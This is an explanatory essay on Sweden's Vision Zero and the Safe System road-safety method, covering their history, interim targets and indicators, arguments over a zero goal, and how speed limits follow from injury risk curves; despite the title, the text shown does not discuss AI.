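# Vision Zero and the Safe System: road safety results across countries and what they imply for AI risk

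## What Vision Zero and the Safe System are, and what they replaced

Vision Zero is a road safety policy whose goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured in road traffic. The Swedish parliament adopted it on 9 October 1997. The Safe System is the method for reaching that goal. Planners assume that road users will keep making mistakes, and they design roads, vehicles, speeds, road use and emergency care together so that those mistakes do not kill anyone. The Dutch version of the method, Sustainable Safety, dates from 1992.

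Claes Tingvall, who proposed the zero, became director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration shortly before 1995. In *Vision Zero*, his memoir of how the policy began, he treats the phrase as a statement about responsibility, though the zero attracts most of the attention. In his view, system providers must answer for road deaths. A system provider is anyone who designs, builds, regulates or runs part of the road system, such as a road authority or a carmaker.

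### The older approach

Before Vision Zero, most governments tried to prevent crashes mainly by changing how road users behave, through laws, policing, training and campaigns. This enforcement and education approach assumed that crashes happened because road users did something wrong. Swedish traffic law reflected the same view. Belin, Johansson and colleagues (1997), in *The Vision Zero and its Consequences*, observed that it required every road user to show whatever care the circumstances demanded but put no matching duty on the people who designed the roads. Carmakers had slightly more responsibility. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), in *The Vision Zero Handbook*, describe how, until the 1960s, manufacturers only had to make sure the steering and brakes worked. After that they also had to fit seat belts and crumple zones, but drivers were still responsible for whatever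 happened once a legal car had left the factory.

The evidence for blaming drivers looked strong, but it did not show which cause of a crash was easiest to remove. In the 1970s, an American and a British research team studied crashes in depth and found a human factor in 94 to 95% of them, against 28 to 34% for the road and 8 to 12% for the vehicle. Fred Wegman and colleagues, Dutch researchers who wrote the history of Sustainable Safety, add that police records also emphasise human error, because officers attend a crash to find out who broke the law. The percentages add up to well over 100 because many crashes have several contributing factors, and the one a road authority can most easily remove may not be the human error. Drivers will always get tired, for example, but the road affects whether a tired driver meets an oncoming lorry.

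The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson goes further, arguing that picking out "the cause" of an accident is partly a moral choice. His test case is a chainsaw so powerful that nobody can control it at full throttle. It has a dial showing the legal maximum, and hundreds of people die each year because users exceed it. Hansson has put this case to many audiences, and everyone has blamed the manufacturer rather than the users. Yet when the machine is a car and the dial is a speedometer, most people blame the driver. The comparison is open to objection, since drivers pass a test and society has had a century to get used to cars, but it shows that the 90% figure partly reflects where investigators chose to look.

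Hansson recounts 1978 work on child pedestrians by the British psychologists Howarth and Repetto-Wright. Police reports on crashes involving children typically said that the child had run heedlessly into the road. But when the psychologists watched children crossing, they saw that most were alert and often frightened, and that they sometimes misjudged a car's speed. The psychologists proposed shifting the blame to drivers. They rejected bridges, underpasses and school buses, partly because of the cost and partly because they disliked the idea that nobody was at fault.

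Road deaths had fallen substantially under the older approach. Swedish deaths per 100,000 people fell from 17 in 1964 to 9.1 in 1982, and the Dutch cut annual deaths by about 60% between 1970 and 1990, a period of new laws on alcohol, speed, seat belts and helmets. But Sweden's annual deaths then rose from 758 in 1982 to 904 in 1989 as traffic grew, with most of the obvious laws already in force. In the Netherlands the decline stopped in the late 1980s, and researchers concluded that the government would miss its target for 2000 if it continued its existing policies. Dutch safety plans had become long lists of separate measures with no theory connecting them.

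Swedish officials first responded by pushing harder on behaviour. The strategy that the Road Administration published in 1994, under the psychologist Kåre Rumar, aimed mainly to change people's attitudes to risk. It drew on the theory that drivers respond to a safer road or car by driving faster, which reduces the gains from engineering. A few researchers held that this cancels the gains entirely. If they were right, Vision Zero could not work, because drivers would offset the benefit of every barrier by driving more recklessly. Tingvall dismisses the theory as never validated.

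Swedish road deaths were falling again by 1995 and were down 37% since 1989. Belin and colleagues attributed this mainly to stagnating traffic, helped by higher petrol prices and fewer young drivers, and they expected deaths to rise once the economy recovered. So officials were drafting a radical policy while deaths were falling, but they did not trust the fall to last. Measuring Vision Zero from a 1989 baseline therefore credits it with a fall that came before the vote.

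### How Sweden adopted zero

Tingvall came from the insurance company Folksam, where he had worked on child seats and crash injuries. On 26 January 1995 the new transport minister, Ines Uusmann, visited the Road Administration and asked how many deaths the country should have as its long-term target. Tingvall answered "Zero!" Uusmann had a background in occupational health, where employers may not trade a worker's life against profit, and she liked the answer. Tingvall's director general did not like it, and came by that evening to tell him that a safety director who talked about zero would probably not last long. The director general later resigned after a conflict with the minister, and his successor gave Tingvall a department.

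Tingvall admits that there was no plan and that most of the parts already existed. The ethics came from workplace safety and medicine. The physics came from William Haddon, the first head of the American road safety agency, who had argued in the 1960s that crashes injure people by exposing them to more kinetic energy than the body can absorb. A colleague's talk on roundabouts persuaded Tingvall. Compared with an ordinary junction, a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90% but hardly changed the number of minor-injury crashes. Drivers still made mistakes, but the way the junction was built meant they made them at lower speeds and gentler angles, which their cars could cope with.

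Tingvall wrote up the idea during 1995 with Roger Johansson and Lars Stenborg, and presented it at the national safety conference in Tylösand without asking his superiors. Uusmann presented it to the public in August. A task force of civil servants then examined 28 topics, and the ministry sent its memorandum to more than 100 organisations for comment. Most approved, but the national transport research institute objected that putting safety above everything else would waste public money. Other ministries had meanwhile weakened the concrete proposals, and the government postponed most of them. As a result, Bill 1996/97:137, which reached parliament on 22 May 1997, set a long-term direction but contained few measures.

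That helps to explain why it passed so easily in October, by 271 votes to 15 with 68 members absent. The 15 were Greens who supported Vision Zero but wanted sub-goals added, especially for children. The decision replaced goals from 1982 that called for the total number of people killed and injured to fall steadily. Since those goals added deaths and minor injuries together, a government could in principle have met them while deaths rose. The new goal covered only deaths and serious injuries, and the decision required the design and function of the road system to adapt to it. Parliament confirmed the decision in 2004, and the government renewed its commitment in 2016, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, the official history from Trafikverket, the transport administration.

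### Sustainable Safety

The Dutch developed a similar approach through a more orderly process. The transport ministry asked SWOV, the national road safety research institute, for a new vision, and SWOV published one in 1992 after consulting other researchers, practitioners and officials. The vision's three original principles concern the layout of the road network. Each road should have one function: carrying through traffic, distributing it, or giving access to homes and shops. Drivers should be able to tell from a road's appearance what to expect and how to behave. Where speeds are medium or high, the traffic sharing a road should be alike in mass, speed and direction, a principle the Dutch call homogeneity.

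Some simple mechanics shows why those three properties matter. Suppose two vehicles of mass m₁ and m₂ collide and move on together. The sudden change in speed that vehicle 1 undergoes, which largely governs how badly its occupants fare, is

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed.

If two cars of equal mass collide while travelling the same way at 80 and 90 km/h, the closing speed is 10 km/h and each car's speed changes by 5 km/h. If they collide head-on at those speeds, the closing speed is 170 km/h and each car's speed changes by 85 km/h. When a 1.5-tonne car and a 30-tonne lorry collide head-on, both at 80 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 152 km/h and the lorry's by about 8 km/h. Where traffic cannot be alike, as with bicycles and cars on a residential street, the principle requires either separating it or slowing it down. A second edition in 2005 added that roadsides should limit the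 harm from errors, that other road users should allow for them, and that road users should be able to judge their own fitness to drive.

### Four principles and six pillars

International bodies later fused the Swedish and Dutch ideas into a standard form. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025), in *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, a review for the Norwegian road authority, set out its four principles:

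1. People make mistakes, and the traffic system must tolerate them.
2. The body can take only so much force, and crash forces must stay below that limit.
3. Those who design, build, manage and use roads and vehicles share responsibility for safety with the emergency services.
4. Every part of the system needs strengthening, so that if one part fails the others still protect people.

The fourth comes from industrial safety, where engineers call it defence in depth. If three layers of protection each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But the layers may not fail independently. A car doing 160 km/h can overwhelm the barrier, the crumple zone and the seat belt at once, which is one reason speed is so central to the method.

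Each of the six pillars covers part of the work. The table applies them to one crash, in which a tired driver on a two-lane country road with a 90 km/h limit drifts across the centre line into an oncoming car.

| Pillar | What it covers | What it could change in this crash |
|---|---|---|
| Road safety management | A lead agency, strategy, targets and monitoring | Investigators ask what the road authority could have done, and someone has a budget to act on the answer |
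| Safe infrastructure | Roads with protection built in | A median barrier keeps the car on its own side |
| Safe vehicles | Standards, consumer ratings, incentives | The car warns the driver or steers back, brakes before impact, and protects its occupants |
| Safe speeds | Speeds within what the body tolerates | Without a barrier, the limit drops to 70 km/h |
| Safe road users | Enforcement and education | Fewer people drive exhausted, and more wear belts |
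| Post-crash care | Rescue, treatment, rehabilitation | An ambulance arrives in time |

Under the older approach, the police establish that the driver crossed the line and record the cause as human error. If he survives, a court may convict him. The road authority might pay for a campaign about fatigue, which may well keep some tired people off the road. But the road itself doesn't change, so the next driver who falls asleep there can also drift into oncoming traffic. Under the Safe System, the driver can still be convicted, but the road authority also has to choose between putting up a barrier and lowering the speed limit.

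The barrier doesn't stop drivers from drifting. It may even increase the number of recorded crashes, since some drivers who would have drifted across an empty lane and back now hit a steel rope. This is acceptable under Vision Zero because the goal is to prevent death and lasting injury. The pillars can also conflict with each other. For example, Norwegian authorities have used median barriers sparingly on ordinary two-lane roads, partly because a crash could block the way for the ambulance.

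Policing and education still have their own pillar in the Safe System. Every country that adopted it went on fining speeders and testing drivers for alcohol, often more than before, so there is no clean comparison between countries that relied on design and those that relied on policing.

### Who answers when a driver breaks the rules

The Swedish policy assigns responsibility in three steps, which Belin and colleagues set out in 1997. System providers are always ultimately responsible for the safety of the whole system. Road users must follow the rules. If road users break them through "a lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability", or if people get hurt anyway, the providers must take further measures. The word "acceptance" matters because it covers drivers who know the speed limit and ignore it. Tingvall recalls that this passage was so controversial that it went in and out of the draft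 from one day to the next.

Drivers remain liable for speeding under the rule, although critics feared that citizens would stop behaving responsibly once the state had taken the burden from them. The provider, in turn, has to make a similar crash less deadly. Enforcement against providers is weaker. Belin (2012), in *Public Road Safety Policy Change and Its Implementation*, found that Swedish law had incorporated their responsibility only minimally. Two government inquiries proposed binding rules, but little of either proposal reached parliament, so a Swedish road authority's duty is mostly moral and political.

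Norway's Vision Zero seems to hold the system responsible for less than Sweden's does. As Nævestad and colleagues read it, the Norwegian version requires the system to protect people from the consequences of normal, unintended errors, but does not clearly extend this to deliberate violations. If a man drives at 120 km/h in an 80 zone and hits a rock face, the Swedish authorities must look for a remedy, such as a guardrail or a speed camera, while the Norwegian authorities may not have to. The researchers suggest this is because Norway has many county roads with little traffic, and making all of them survivable for deliberate speeders looks unrealistic.

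### How the policy spread

In 1997, before Sweden had voted on Vision Zero, the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels campaign group, described the proposal as radical in *Visions, Targets & Strategies*. Norway's parliament adopted Vision Zero in February 2001 with every party in favour. By then Tingvall had moved to Monash University in Melbourne, where the head of the state road authority heard the idea and hated it. Eric Howard, an official there, or someone on his staff, renamed it "Safe System" to make it less provocative. By Tingvall's account, the content was identical. The OECD, the World Bank and the World Health Organization took up the new name. The European Commission set out in 2011 to bring road deaths close to zero by 2050, and in 2020 the UN General Assembly declared a second decade of action on road safety. Local versions differ a good deal, and Nævestad and colleagues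 remark that there may be as many Vision Zeros as there are places that have adopted one.

### What the figures count

Most international statistics define a road death as one that occurs within 30 days of the crash. Definitions of serious injury vary much more, and the count depends heavily on which one is used. In the mid-1990s, Sweden had about 600 road deaths a year, 12,000 to 15,000 people in hospital after crashes, and 60,000 to 80,000 injured in all. Vision Zero defined serious injury as long-term loss of health, and Swedish authorities began collecting hospital data to measure it. Norway's parliament spoke of permanent injury, but the Norwegian count of people killed or seriously injured (KSI) relies on police reports. EU statisticians prefer a medical scale, on which an injury counts as serious from grade 3 of 6. A KSI trend can therefore change because injuries are recorded differently,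 and deaths are a more reliable basis for comparing countries.

Deaths per 100,000 people measure the size of the public health problem, and deaths per billion kilometres measure how dangerous it is to travel. In Sweden in the early 1990s, the rate per billion kilometres was 77 for motorcyclists, 5.8 for car drivers and 0.07 for train passengers. This gap between road and rail was one of the best arguments for Vision Zero. The two rates can change by different amounts in the same country. Over about fifty years, the Dutch population grew by 30%, kilometres travelled quadrupled, and deaths per person fell by 80%. Because each person was travelling about three times as far, deaths per kilometre must have fallen by roughly 93%.

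## Setting a target of zero and the interim targets below it

When the Swedish parliament adopted the goal of zero in 1997, it set no date for reaching it. To act on the goal, a road authority needs to know how far deaths should fall by a given year and what has to change on the roads for that to happen. Sweden determines both through a system called management by objectives. The government sets a dated interim target, and analysts work out which measurable conditions would achieve it. Each condition is a safety performance indicator, such as the share of traffic that keeps to the speed limit. Officials meet every year to compare these indicators with the plan.

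### From zero to a number for each year

Sweden's interim target for 2020 was at most 220 road deaths. It met the target with 204, in a year when the pandemic reduced traffic. In spring 2020 the government set the next target, which was to halve deaths from an average of 266 in 2017–2019 to at most 133 in 2030, and to cut serious injuries by at least 25%.

Halving deaths in the twelve years from 2018, the middle of the baseline period, takes a steady annual fall of

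r = 1 − (133 / 266)^(1/12) ≈ 5.6%.

To stay on that curve, Sweden could have at most 211 road deaths in 2022, and it had 227. In 2025 the limit was about 178, and 203 people died.

However, a single year's count is weak evidence. Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022*, the official follow-up for that year, that chance alone can move annual deaths by as much as 15%. The overshoot in 2022 was half that size, so it could have been chance. The share of drivers who speed is much steadier from year to year, which is one reason to track indicators like it as well as deaths.

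Trafikverket chose its indicators by describing a road system with almost no deaths in 2050 and then working out what would have to be in place by 2030. It concluded that planned roadworks and better cars would not reliably be enough, which made drivers' compliance with speed limits the crucial factor. A new safety system in cars takes up to 30 years to reach its full benefit, because old cars stay on the road, so most of the gain from new vehicle technology will come after 2030.

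Researchers must have established that changes in an indicator go with changes in deaths or serious injuries. Officials must be able to measure it easily and in the same way every year, and the indicator itself should stay the same over time. Hurtig and colleagues prefer a measurement that is comparable from year to year over one that perfectly represents the whole country. Analysts then use a model, based on in-depth crash investigations and the national injury database, to estimate the level each indicator must reach by 2030. If every indicator reaches its level, deaths should fall to 133.

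The table gives the main indicators. The 2024 values come from Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*, a short summary of that year's analysis, and the rest come from Hurtig and colleagues.

| Indicator | 2020 | Latest value | Needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic within the speed limit, state roads | 49% | 54% (2024) | 80% |
| Traffic within the speed limit, municipal roads | 67% | 63% (2021) | 80% |
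| Traffic on roads with a median barrier, state roads with limits of 90–120 km/h | 85% | 85% (2024) | 96% |
| Traffic through junctions rated good or very good, state roads | no value | 74% (2022) | 85% |
| Safe crossings for walkers, cyclists and mopeds, state roads | 60% | 63% (2024) | 80% |
| Safe crossings for the same groups, municipal roads | 50% | 55% (2024) | 75% |
| Urban streets with a limit of 30 or 40 rather than 50 km/h | 65% | 69% (2022) | 99% |
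| New cars with five stars in Euro NCAP crash tests | 89% | 86% (2022) | 90% |
| Car occupants wearing a seat belt | 97.9% | 95.7% (2021) | 99.5% |
| Cyclists wearing a helmet | 47% | 47% (2024) | 80% |
| Traffic with a sober driver | no value | no value | 99.9% |

Most of these indicators are far behind target. The barrier figure is the most awkward for the state, because building barriers is its responsibility. The share of traffic on protected fast roads was 85% in both 2020 and 2024. The state had also planned to finish matching speed limits to each road's safety standard by 2025, but it postponed this to 2030 and decided to give more weight to mobility. Under the older approach, officials would probably have blamed the same death toll on careless drivers. With the indicators, they can see how much of the shortfall is their own responsibility.

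The yearly review is held at a public results conference. In May 2026 the heads of Trafikverket, the Transport Agency and the Work Environment Authority debated the figures live with the national police chief, and the infrastructure minister sent a recorded message. Trafikverket published its analysis the same day, along with an action plan in which 38 organisations promised 300 measures. The review can embarrass people but has no power to make them act. In *GNS möte nr 2 2026*, the minutes of the group that coordinates Vision Zero, Mörk (2026) recorded that several indicators would need a pace of work that is hard to achieve in practice.

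*Måluppföljningens indikatorer och mått 2026* (2026), a review by the Swedish government's transport analysis agency, Trafikanalys, used a provisional count of 208 road deaths for 2025. On that count, deaths had fallen by 3.4% a year since the baseline and would have to fall by at least 8.6% a year to meet the 2030 target. The final count of 203 lowers the required rate to about 8.1%. If deaths keep falling at 3.4% a year, Sweden will have about 170 in 2030.

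### What other governments chose

Norway aims to have no more than 350 people killed or seriously injured in 2030, with no more than 50 killed. The combined count is larger and less erratic than the count of deaths alone, and the separate limit on deaths prevents officials from meeting the target only by reducing injuries. Norway's limit on deaths is also stricter than Sweden's, at about 0.9 per 100,000 people compared with roughly 1.25 for Sweden's limit of 133.

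The EU wants to halve road deaths and serious injuries by 2030, on the way to almost no deaths by 2050. Its baseline for deaths is 2019 alone. Sweden had relatively few road deaths that year, so halving them would allow it only 110. Sweden's own target is also to halve deaths, but from a higher baseline, so it allows 23 more.

FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026) puts EU road deaths in 2025 at around 19,400, 3% fewer than the year before. ETSC's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026) puts the fall since 2019 at 15%. Steady progress towards the target would have cut deaths by about 31% over the same period, and meeting it would now take a fall of about 10% every year until 2030. The EU regulates cars but doesn't build or police most roads, so it depends on its member governments for much of this reduction.

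New York City adopted Vision Zero in 2014 and promised zero traffic deaths by 2024, a target it missed by a wide margin. Sweden sets no date for reaching zero and dates only its interim targets, so it can miss one without abandoning the goal. A steady percentage reduction never reaches zero, so New York's promise can't be checked against a yearly path in the way Sweden's interim targets can. Once the deadline has passed, the city has to explain why anyone should believe the next one.

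### Whether numerical targets speed up the fall in deaths

Countries with targets have done better on average, but it is hard to tell how much of this the targets caused. *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, by Wong, Sze and colleagues, studied 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. It compared deaths before and after each target with deaths in comparison countries, and found larger falls in the countries with targets. A later note, *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets*, corrected the estimates, so the size of that early effect is uncertain.

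Wong and Sze (2010), in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?*, tested whether targets have a lasting effect, using a different method, a different time scale and new comparison countries. They checked whether the long-run trend in deaths changed, as well as whether the level dropped. The trend improved in all seven countries they analysed, which counts against the effect fading after the launch as ministers change and attention moves on. However, Wong and Sze allow that the targets may not themselves have reduced deaths, and treat them as a sign of how committed the road authorities were.

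All this research has that problem of cause, because a government that sets a target has usually decided to do something about road deaths already, and would probably have cut them somewhat without the number. WSP's *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a consultancy report for the British transport department, found that deaths had fallen by 23% from 2010 in countries with a target and by 12% in countries without. The two groups had done about equally well before 2010, so the gap is some evidence that targets help. But it is a poor estimate of how much, because the group without targets was only Britain, Switzerland, Israel and Canada, and their results differed widely. British deaths had fallen by 43% in the decade to 2010, then rose by 1% over the next nine years, after the government let its targets lapse. Switzerland had one of the largest falls of all without a target,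 having tightened its drink-driving rules and speeding penalties and treated high-risk sites.

Sze, Wong and Lee, in *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, examined whether 29 countries met the 55 targets they set between 1981 and 2009. On average, these called for a 34% cut over nine years. Targets that required a fall of 4.5% a year or more were much less likely to be met, with an odds ratio of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.46). If three in four of the easier targets were met, for example, that ratio would imply that about one in four of the demanding ones were.

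Sweden's 5.6% a year and the EU's 6.1% both fall in the demanding group, as does Sweden's target for 2020, which it did meet. The result doesn't show that governments should aim lower. A country that aims for a 50% cut and achieves 40% misses its target, but it prevents far more deaths than one that meets a 10% target by achieving 12%.

### How a target fails

The clearest weakness in Sweden's system is on municipal streets, where nobody is fully responsible for safety. Nearly two-thirds of the cyclists killed between 2019 and 2024 died on the municipal network. Trafikverket runs the national system but has less of a mandate to measure conditions on municipal streets, according to the minutes of the GNS group's March meeting (Mörk 2026, *GNS möte nr 1 2026*). A participant at that meeting complained that the results conference mostly gives advice about state roads. Trafikverket surveys selected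 municipalities on how systematically they work to make walking and cycling safe. In 2021 only 15% reached a high level, against the 70% needed by 2030, and later rounds found no improvement. The results are also not fully reliable, because the answers can depend on which official fills in the form.

A target can also lack an indicator. About a quarter of Swedish road deaths involve alcohol or drugs, and the country's plan sets a target of 99.9% of traffic having a sober driver. But officials had not established a starting value for 2020, so they can't say how far they are from the target. Most countries have less information than Sweden for judging their progress. WSP found that around a third of them routinely check deaths partway through a strategy, and far fewer track indicators.

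Sweden's progress on serious injuries looks different depending on the measure. Police reported 1,597 people severely injured in 2025, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, which is already below the 2030 ceiling of 1,605 that follows from a 25% cut in the police count. Hospital data, which count injuries likely to leave a lasting impairment of at least 1%, show about 5,000 people seriously injured in 2025, against a maximum of 2,800 in 2030.

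Changes in reporting have affected both counts. Trafikanalys thinks the police miss many injuries, partly because they have given crash reports low priority since 2013. The hospital count has risen partly because a new law lets hospitals register cases without patients' consent, but also because electric scooters have injured more people. A minister who wanted to declare success could choose the police figure, but Sweden's official follow-up relies on the hospital figure, which makes the government look worse but is closer to Vision Zero's aim.

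An interim target is also weak if nobody believes its date. The European Commission's *Final outcome targets* describes a country that decided in 1997 to halve its deaths by 2005, made a poor start and moved the date to 2010. A government may have good reasons to move a date, but if road authorities expect it to, the original date puts little pressure on them. Sweden's 2030 target is now close to having this problem, because the country's own coordinating group doubts that the work can go fast enough.

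### Whether zero is a sensible goal

Philosophers and road safety researchers have argued about the target of zero since the late 1990s. In *The Vision Zero Handbook*, Hansson and his co-authors review 13 arguments against it. They reject seven, five of them as misreadings of the policy, and find something useful in the other six. The handbook is hardly a neutral source, since Tingvall and Belin are among its editors, but the review describes the critics' case in enough detail for readers to judge it.

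Many people's first objection is that aiming for zero is irrational because nobody will ever reach it. In the 1990s, Täby municipality and the county council of Jämtland told the Swedish government that the goal was unrealistic. When researchers interviewed 20 local politicians in 2005, most considered the goal important but unrealistic. Long, who writes about workplace safety, argues that an impossible goal prepares people for failure and makes them cynical. Morgan, a critic of the policy in the Australian state of Victoria, estimates that 25 to 30% of fatal and serious crashes would remain even with automatic braking and lower urban speed limits, though he doesn't publish the details of the case studies behind this estimate.

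Defenders of a zero target reply that people can rationally pursue a goal as long as they can get closer to it. Nobody expects to abolish human trafficking completely, but a government that aimed for some acceptable number of victims would seem monstrous. Psychologists have found that harder goals generally produce more effort, up to the point where people give up. This seems to me to support interim targets as much as a target of zero.

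A weaker form of the objection therefore applies to the interim target. An official can ignore the fact that zero is impossible, but may well give up if meeting the interim target requires deaths to fall by 8% a year when they have been falling at half that rate for years.

Critics also object that Vision Zero rules out weighing lives against other goods. Allsop, a British researcher, wrote in 2005 that safety is for living, and that living is much more than keeping safe. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that the policy could increase deaths overall. A country that spends heavily on preventing the last road deaths has less money for preventing other deaths, and poorer societies also tend to have higher mortality.

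Hansson and his co-authors call the claim that Vision Zero gives safety absolute priority a straw man. If it did, Sweden would have had to close its roads in 1997. They distinguish two ways of setting goals. Economic policymakers compromise first, aiming for a level of unemployment they think is compatible with their other aims. Police forces set the goal first and compromise afterwards. They aim for no manslaughter at all and treat any they don't prevent as a failure. Vision Zero treats road deaths in the second way, so every trade-off is seen as temporary and regrettable. Hansson and his co-authors also doubt Elvik's link between safety spending and mortality, because money spent on barriers is income for someone else, and longevity depends on how equally a country shares its income as well as on the total.

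The straw man charge is a little unfair, since Tingvall wrote in 1997 that "human life cannot be exchanged for some gain". In practice, Sweden does trade lives for other gains, as when it delayed its review of speed limits for the sake of mobility. Tingvall's text also lets an authority pass over a measure if a more cost-effective one would save as many lives. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to spend a given road safety budget. Elvik's point about the size of that budget still holds, because neither a target of zero nor calling the choice regrettable helps a finance minister choose between a median barrier and a hospital ward.

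The third complaint is that Vision Zero excuses reckless road users. Ekelund argued in 1999 that each new safety law leads people to think the state has done their thinking for them, so they stop looking out for risks. Hansson and his co-authors answer that a road authority can take on more responsibility without drivers having less. They also find no evidence for Ekelund's general claim, which would imply that seat belt laws make people less careful in unrelated activities, such as climbing ladders.

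They do concede a narrower version of the objection, that a system which takes over part of the driving for the whole journey, such as collision avoidance, could make drivers less attentive, as automation has done to some pilots. An alcohol interlock, which stops a drunk person from starting the car, has no such effect because it does nothing once the car is moving. So the objection is worth testing for each device, but it doesn't count against the policy as a whole.

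A less familiar criticism is that death counts are an unreliable measure of safety. The psychologist James Reason pointed out that a dangerous organisation can go for years without an accident, and a careful one can have a disaster. Hansson and his co-authors accept this for industries where the main worry is a rare catastrophe. A nuclear plant with dry floors and safe welding may still be close to a meltdown, because the measures that prevent workplace injuries are different from those that prevent meltdowns. Road authorities have less of this problem, since enough people die every year to show where the danger lies, but the risk of a tunnel fire or bridge collapse may not appear in their figures until one happens.

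## Setting speed limits by what the human body survives

Sweden's plan for 2030 depends mainly on drivers keeping to the speed limit, which helps only if the limits are low enough. To judge whether they are, a road authority needs to know which kinds of crash can happen on each road and at what speed each kind is likely to kill someone or cause a lasting injury.

### Why small differences in speed matter

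A vehicle of mass m moving at speed v carries kinetic energy

E = ½mv².

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h carries (50/30)² ≈ 2.8 times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h. For comparison, a fall of 3.5 metres ends at about 30 km/h, a fall of about 10 metres at 50 km/h, and a fall of about 19 metres at 70 km/h.

Speed also affects whether the driver can stop in time. Suppose a child steps out 13 metres ahead of a car, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops just short of the child. At 50 km/h, it travels almost 14 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the child without having slowed down.

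### From an injury risk curve to a speed limit

An injury risk curve gives the probability of death or serious injury at each impact speed. Researchers build one from crashes in which they know the impact speed and what happened to the people involved, and they usually fit an S-shaped curve to the data.

For pedestrians, Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, pooled 15 studies covering about 36,000 people hit by the front of a vehicle. The odds of death rose by about 11% with each extra km/h, and the risk reached 50% at 59 km/h. Those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the curve:

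p = 1 / (1 + 1.107^(59 − v)),

where p is the probability of death and v is the impact speed in km/h. It gives a risk of 5% at 30 km/h, 13% at 40 and 29% at 50.

The 5% is an average of studies that disagree, and the highest individual curve gives a risk of about 20% at 30 km/h. Many older studies used samples with too many deaths, which exaggerated the danger. For 60 km/h, early studies estimated the risk of death at 80 to 90%, a later review that allowed for this problem estimated about 20%, and the pooled curve gives 53%. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. But most of these problems would mean that the true risk at 30 km/h is lower than 5%, and many drivers on a 30 km/h street brake before they hit anyone. Nævestad and colleagues conclude that a 30 km/h limit would prevent nearly all pedestrian deaths.

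To turn an injury risk curve into a speed limit, an authority chooses the risk it will tolerate in a crash, finds the impact speed at which the curve reaches that risk, and adds the speed it expects vehicles to lose before impact. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, work through an example for people in cars, tolerating a 10% risk of death or serious injury. They count an injury as serious if it is grade 3 or higher on the six-grade medical scale that EU statisticians use. Their data cover 2,235 belted front-seat occupants in German crashes, all in modern cars with good safety ratings.

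They estimate that a head-on crash reaches the 10% risk when the car hits at 75 km/h, with a 95% interval of 65 to 90. The estimates for side crashes and for hitting an object are similar. To be cautious, they use the lower ends of the intervals, roughly 60 km/h for every type of crash. They then assume that automatic emergency braking slows the car by 20 km/h before a head-on impact, so the limit can be 80 km/h. They expect no help from the braking system at junctions, so the limit there is 60 km/h.

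Sweden has already lowered limits from 90 to 80 km/h on roads where cars can meet head-on, and this calculation supports that decision. One of the calculation's four authors works for Trafikverket, which made the decision, and the other three work for Autoliv, which makes seat belts and airbags.

The allowance for braking is the least secure step. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review of this research, traces the 20 km/h to a rough estimate for cars built in 2030. The estimate assumes that both cars have the system and that each detects the coming crash a second ahead. There may be much less warning when only the corners of the cars would meet. Drivers can't be relied on to compensate, since only about half of those in one Australian crash investigation had braked before impact. The foundation therefore makes no allowance for braking.

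The definition of a serious injury matters even more. If Lubbe and colleagues had counted injuries of grade 2 and above as serious, the speed that carries a 10% risk of serious injury in a head-on crash would have been 25 km/h instead of 75, and the same arithmetic would have given a limit of about 45 km/h before any allowance for uncertainty. Some grade 2 leg injuries last for life, so Sweden's definition of a serious injury, which is based on lasting impairment, would include them.

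### The original limits against later evidence

Soon after Sweden adopted Vision Zero, officials proposed speed limits of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians or cyclists, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where cars of equal mass can collide head-on. The proposal allowed higher speeds only on roads where none of these crashes could happen, such as motorways with a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

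These limits had a weaker basis than their influence suggests. Authorities around the world have justified them with three curves that the Swedish engineer Per Wramborg published in 2005. The Road Safety Foundation points out that the curves show only the risk of death, although Vision Zero also covers serious injury. Nobody seems to know whether the car occupants in the underlying data were wearing seat belts, or whether the curves use impact speed or the change in speed during the crash. *The relationship between speed and the risk of serious injury* (Doecke, 2023) states that the suggested safe speeds were not derived empirically.

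The table compares the limits with later estimates of the speed at which the risk of death or serious injury reaches 10%. The last column gives the highest traffic speeds for British roads, as agreed by a panel of nine experts that the foundation convened.

| Possible crash | Original limit | Impact speed at 10% risk, across studies | British panel's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h | 20–29 km/h | 20 mph (32 km/h), or 10 mph near schools and hospitals |
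| Car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h | 40–75 km/h | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| Two similar cars meet head-on | 70 km/h | 30–75 km/h | 30 mph (48 km/h) |

The 30 km/h limit protects well against death but less well against serious injury. The 50 km/h limit for side impacts looks about right, or even cautious for modern cars. The 70 km/h limit is the most doubtful of the three.

The most precise speed measurements come from *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (Doecke, Baldock and colleagues, 2020), which used data from 1,274 American vehicles with event data recorders, devices that store a car's speed just before a crash. The risk of death or serious injury reached 10% at 71 km/h in side impacts but at only 53 km/h in head-on ones. Nævestad and colleagues conclude from this that there is no case for raising any of the Vision Zero limits, and that authorities should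 consider limits below 70 km/h where head-on crashes can happen. For authorities that want to keep 70 km/h, they suggest softening crashes between unequal vehicles in some other way, such as with external airbags.

The gap between 53 km/h in America and 75 km/h in Germany has several possible causes. The German sample left out cars with poor crash ratings, and the American crashes date from 2011 to 2015, so the people in them had less protection than a new car gives now. The American study also defined impact speed as half the speed at which the cars approached each other, while the German study used each car's own speed.

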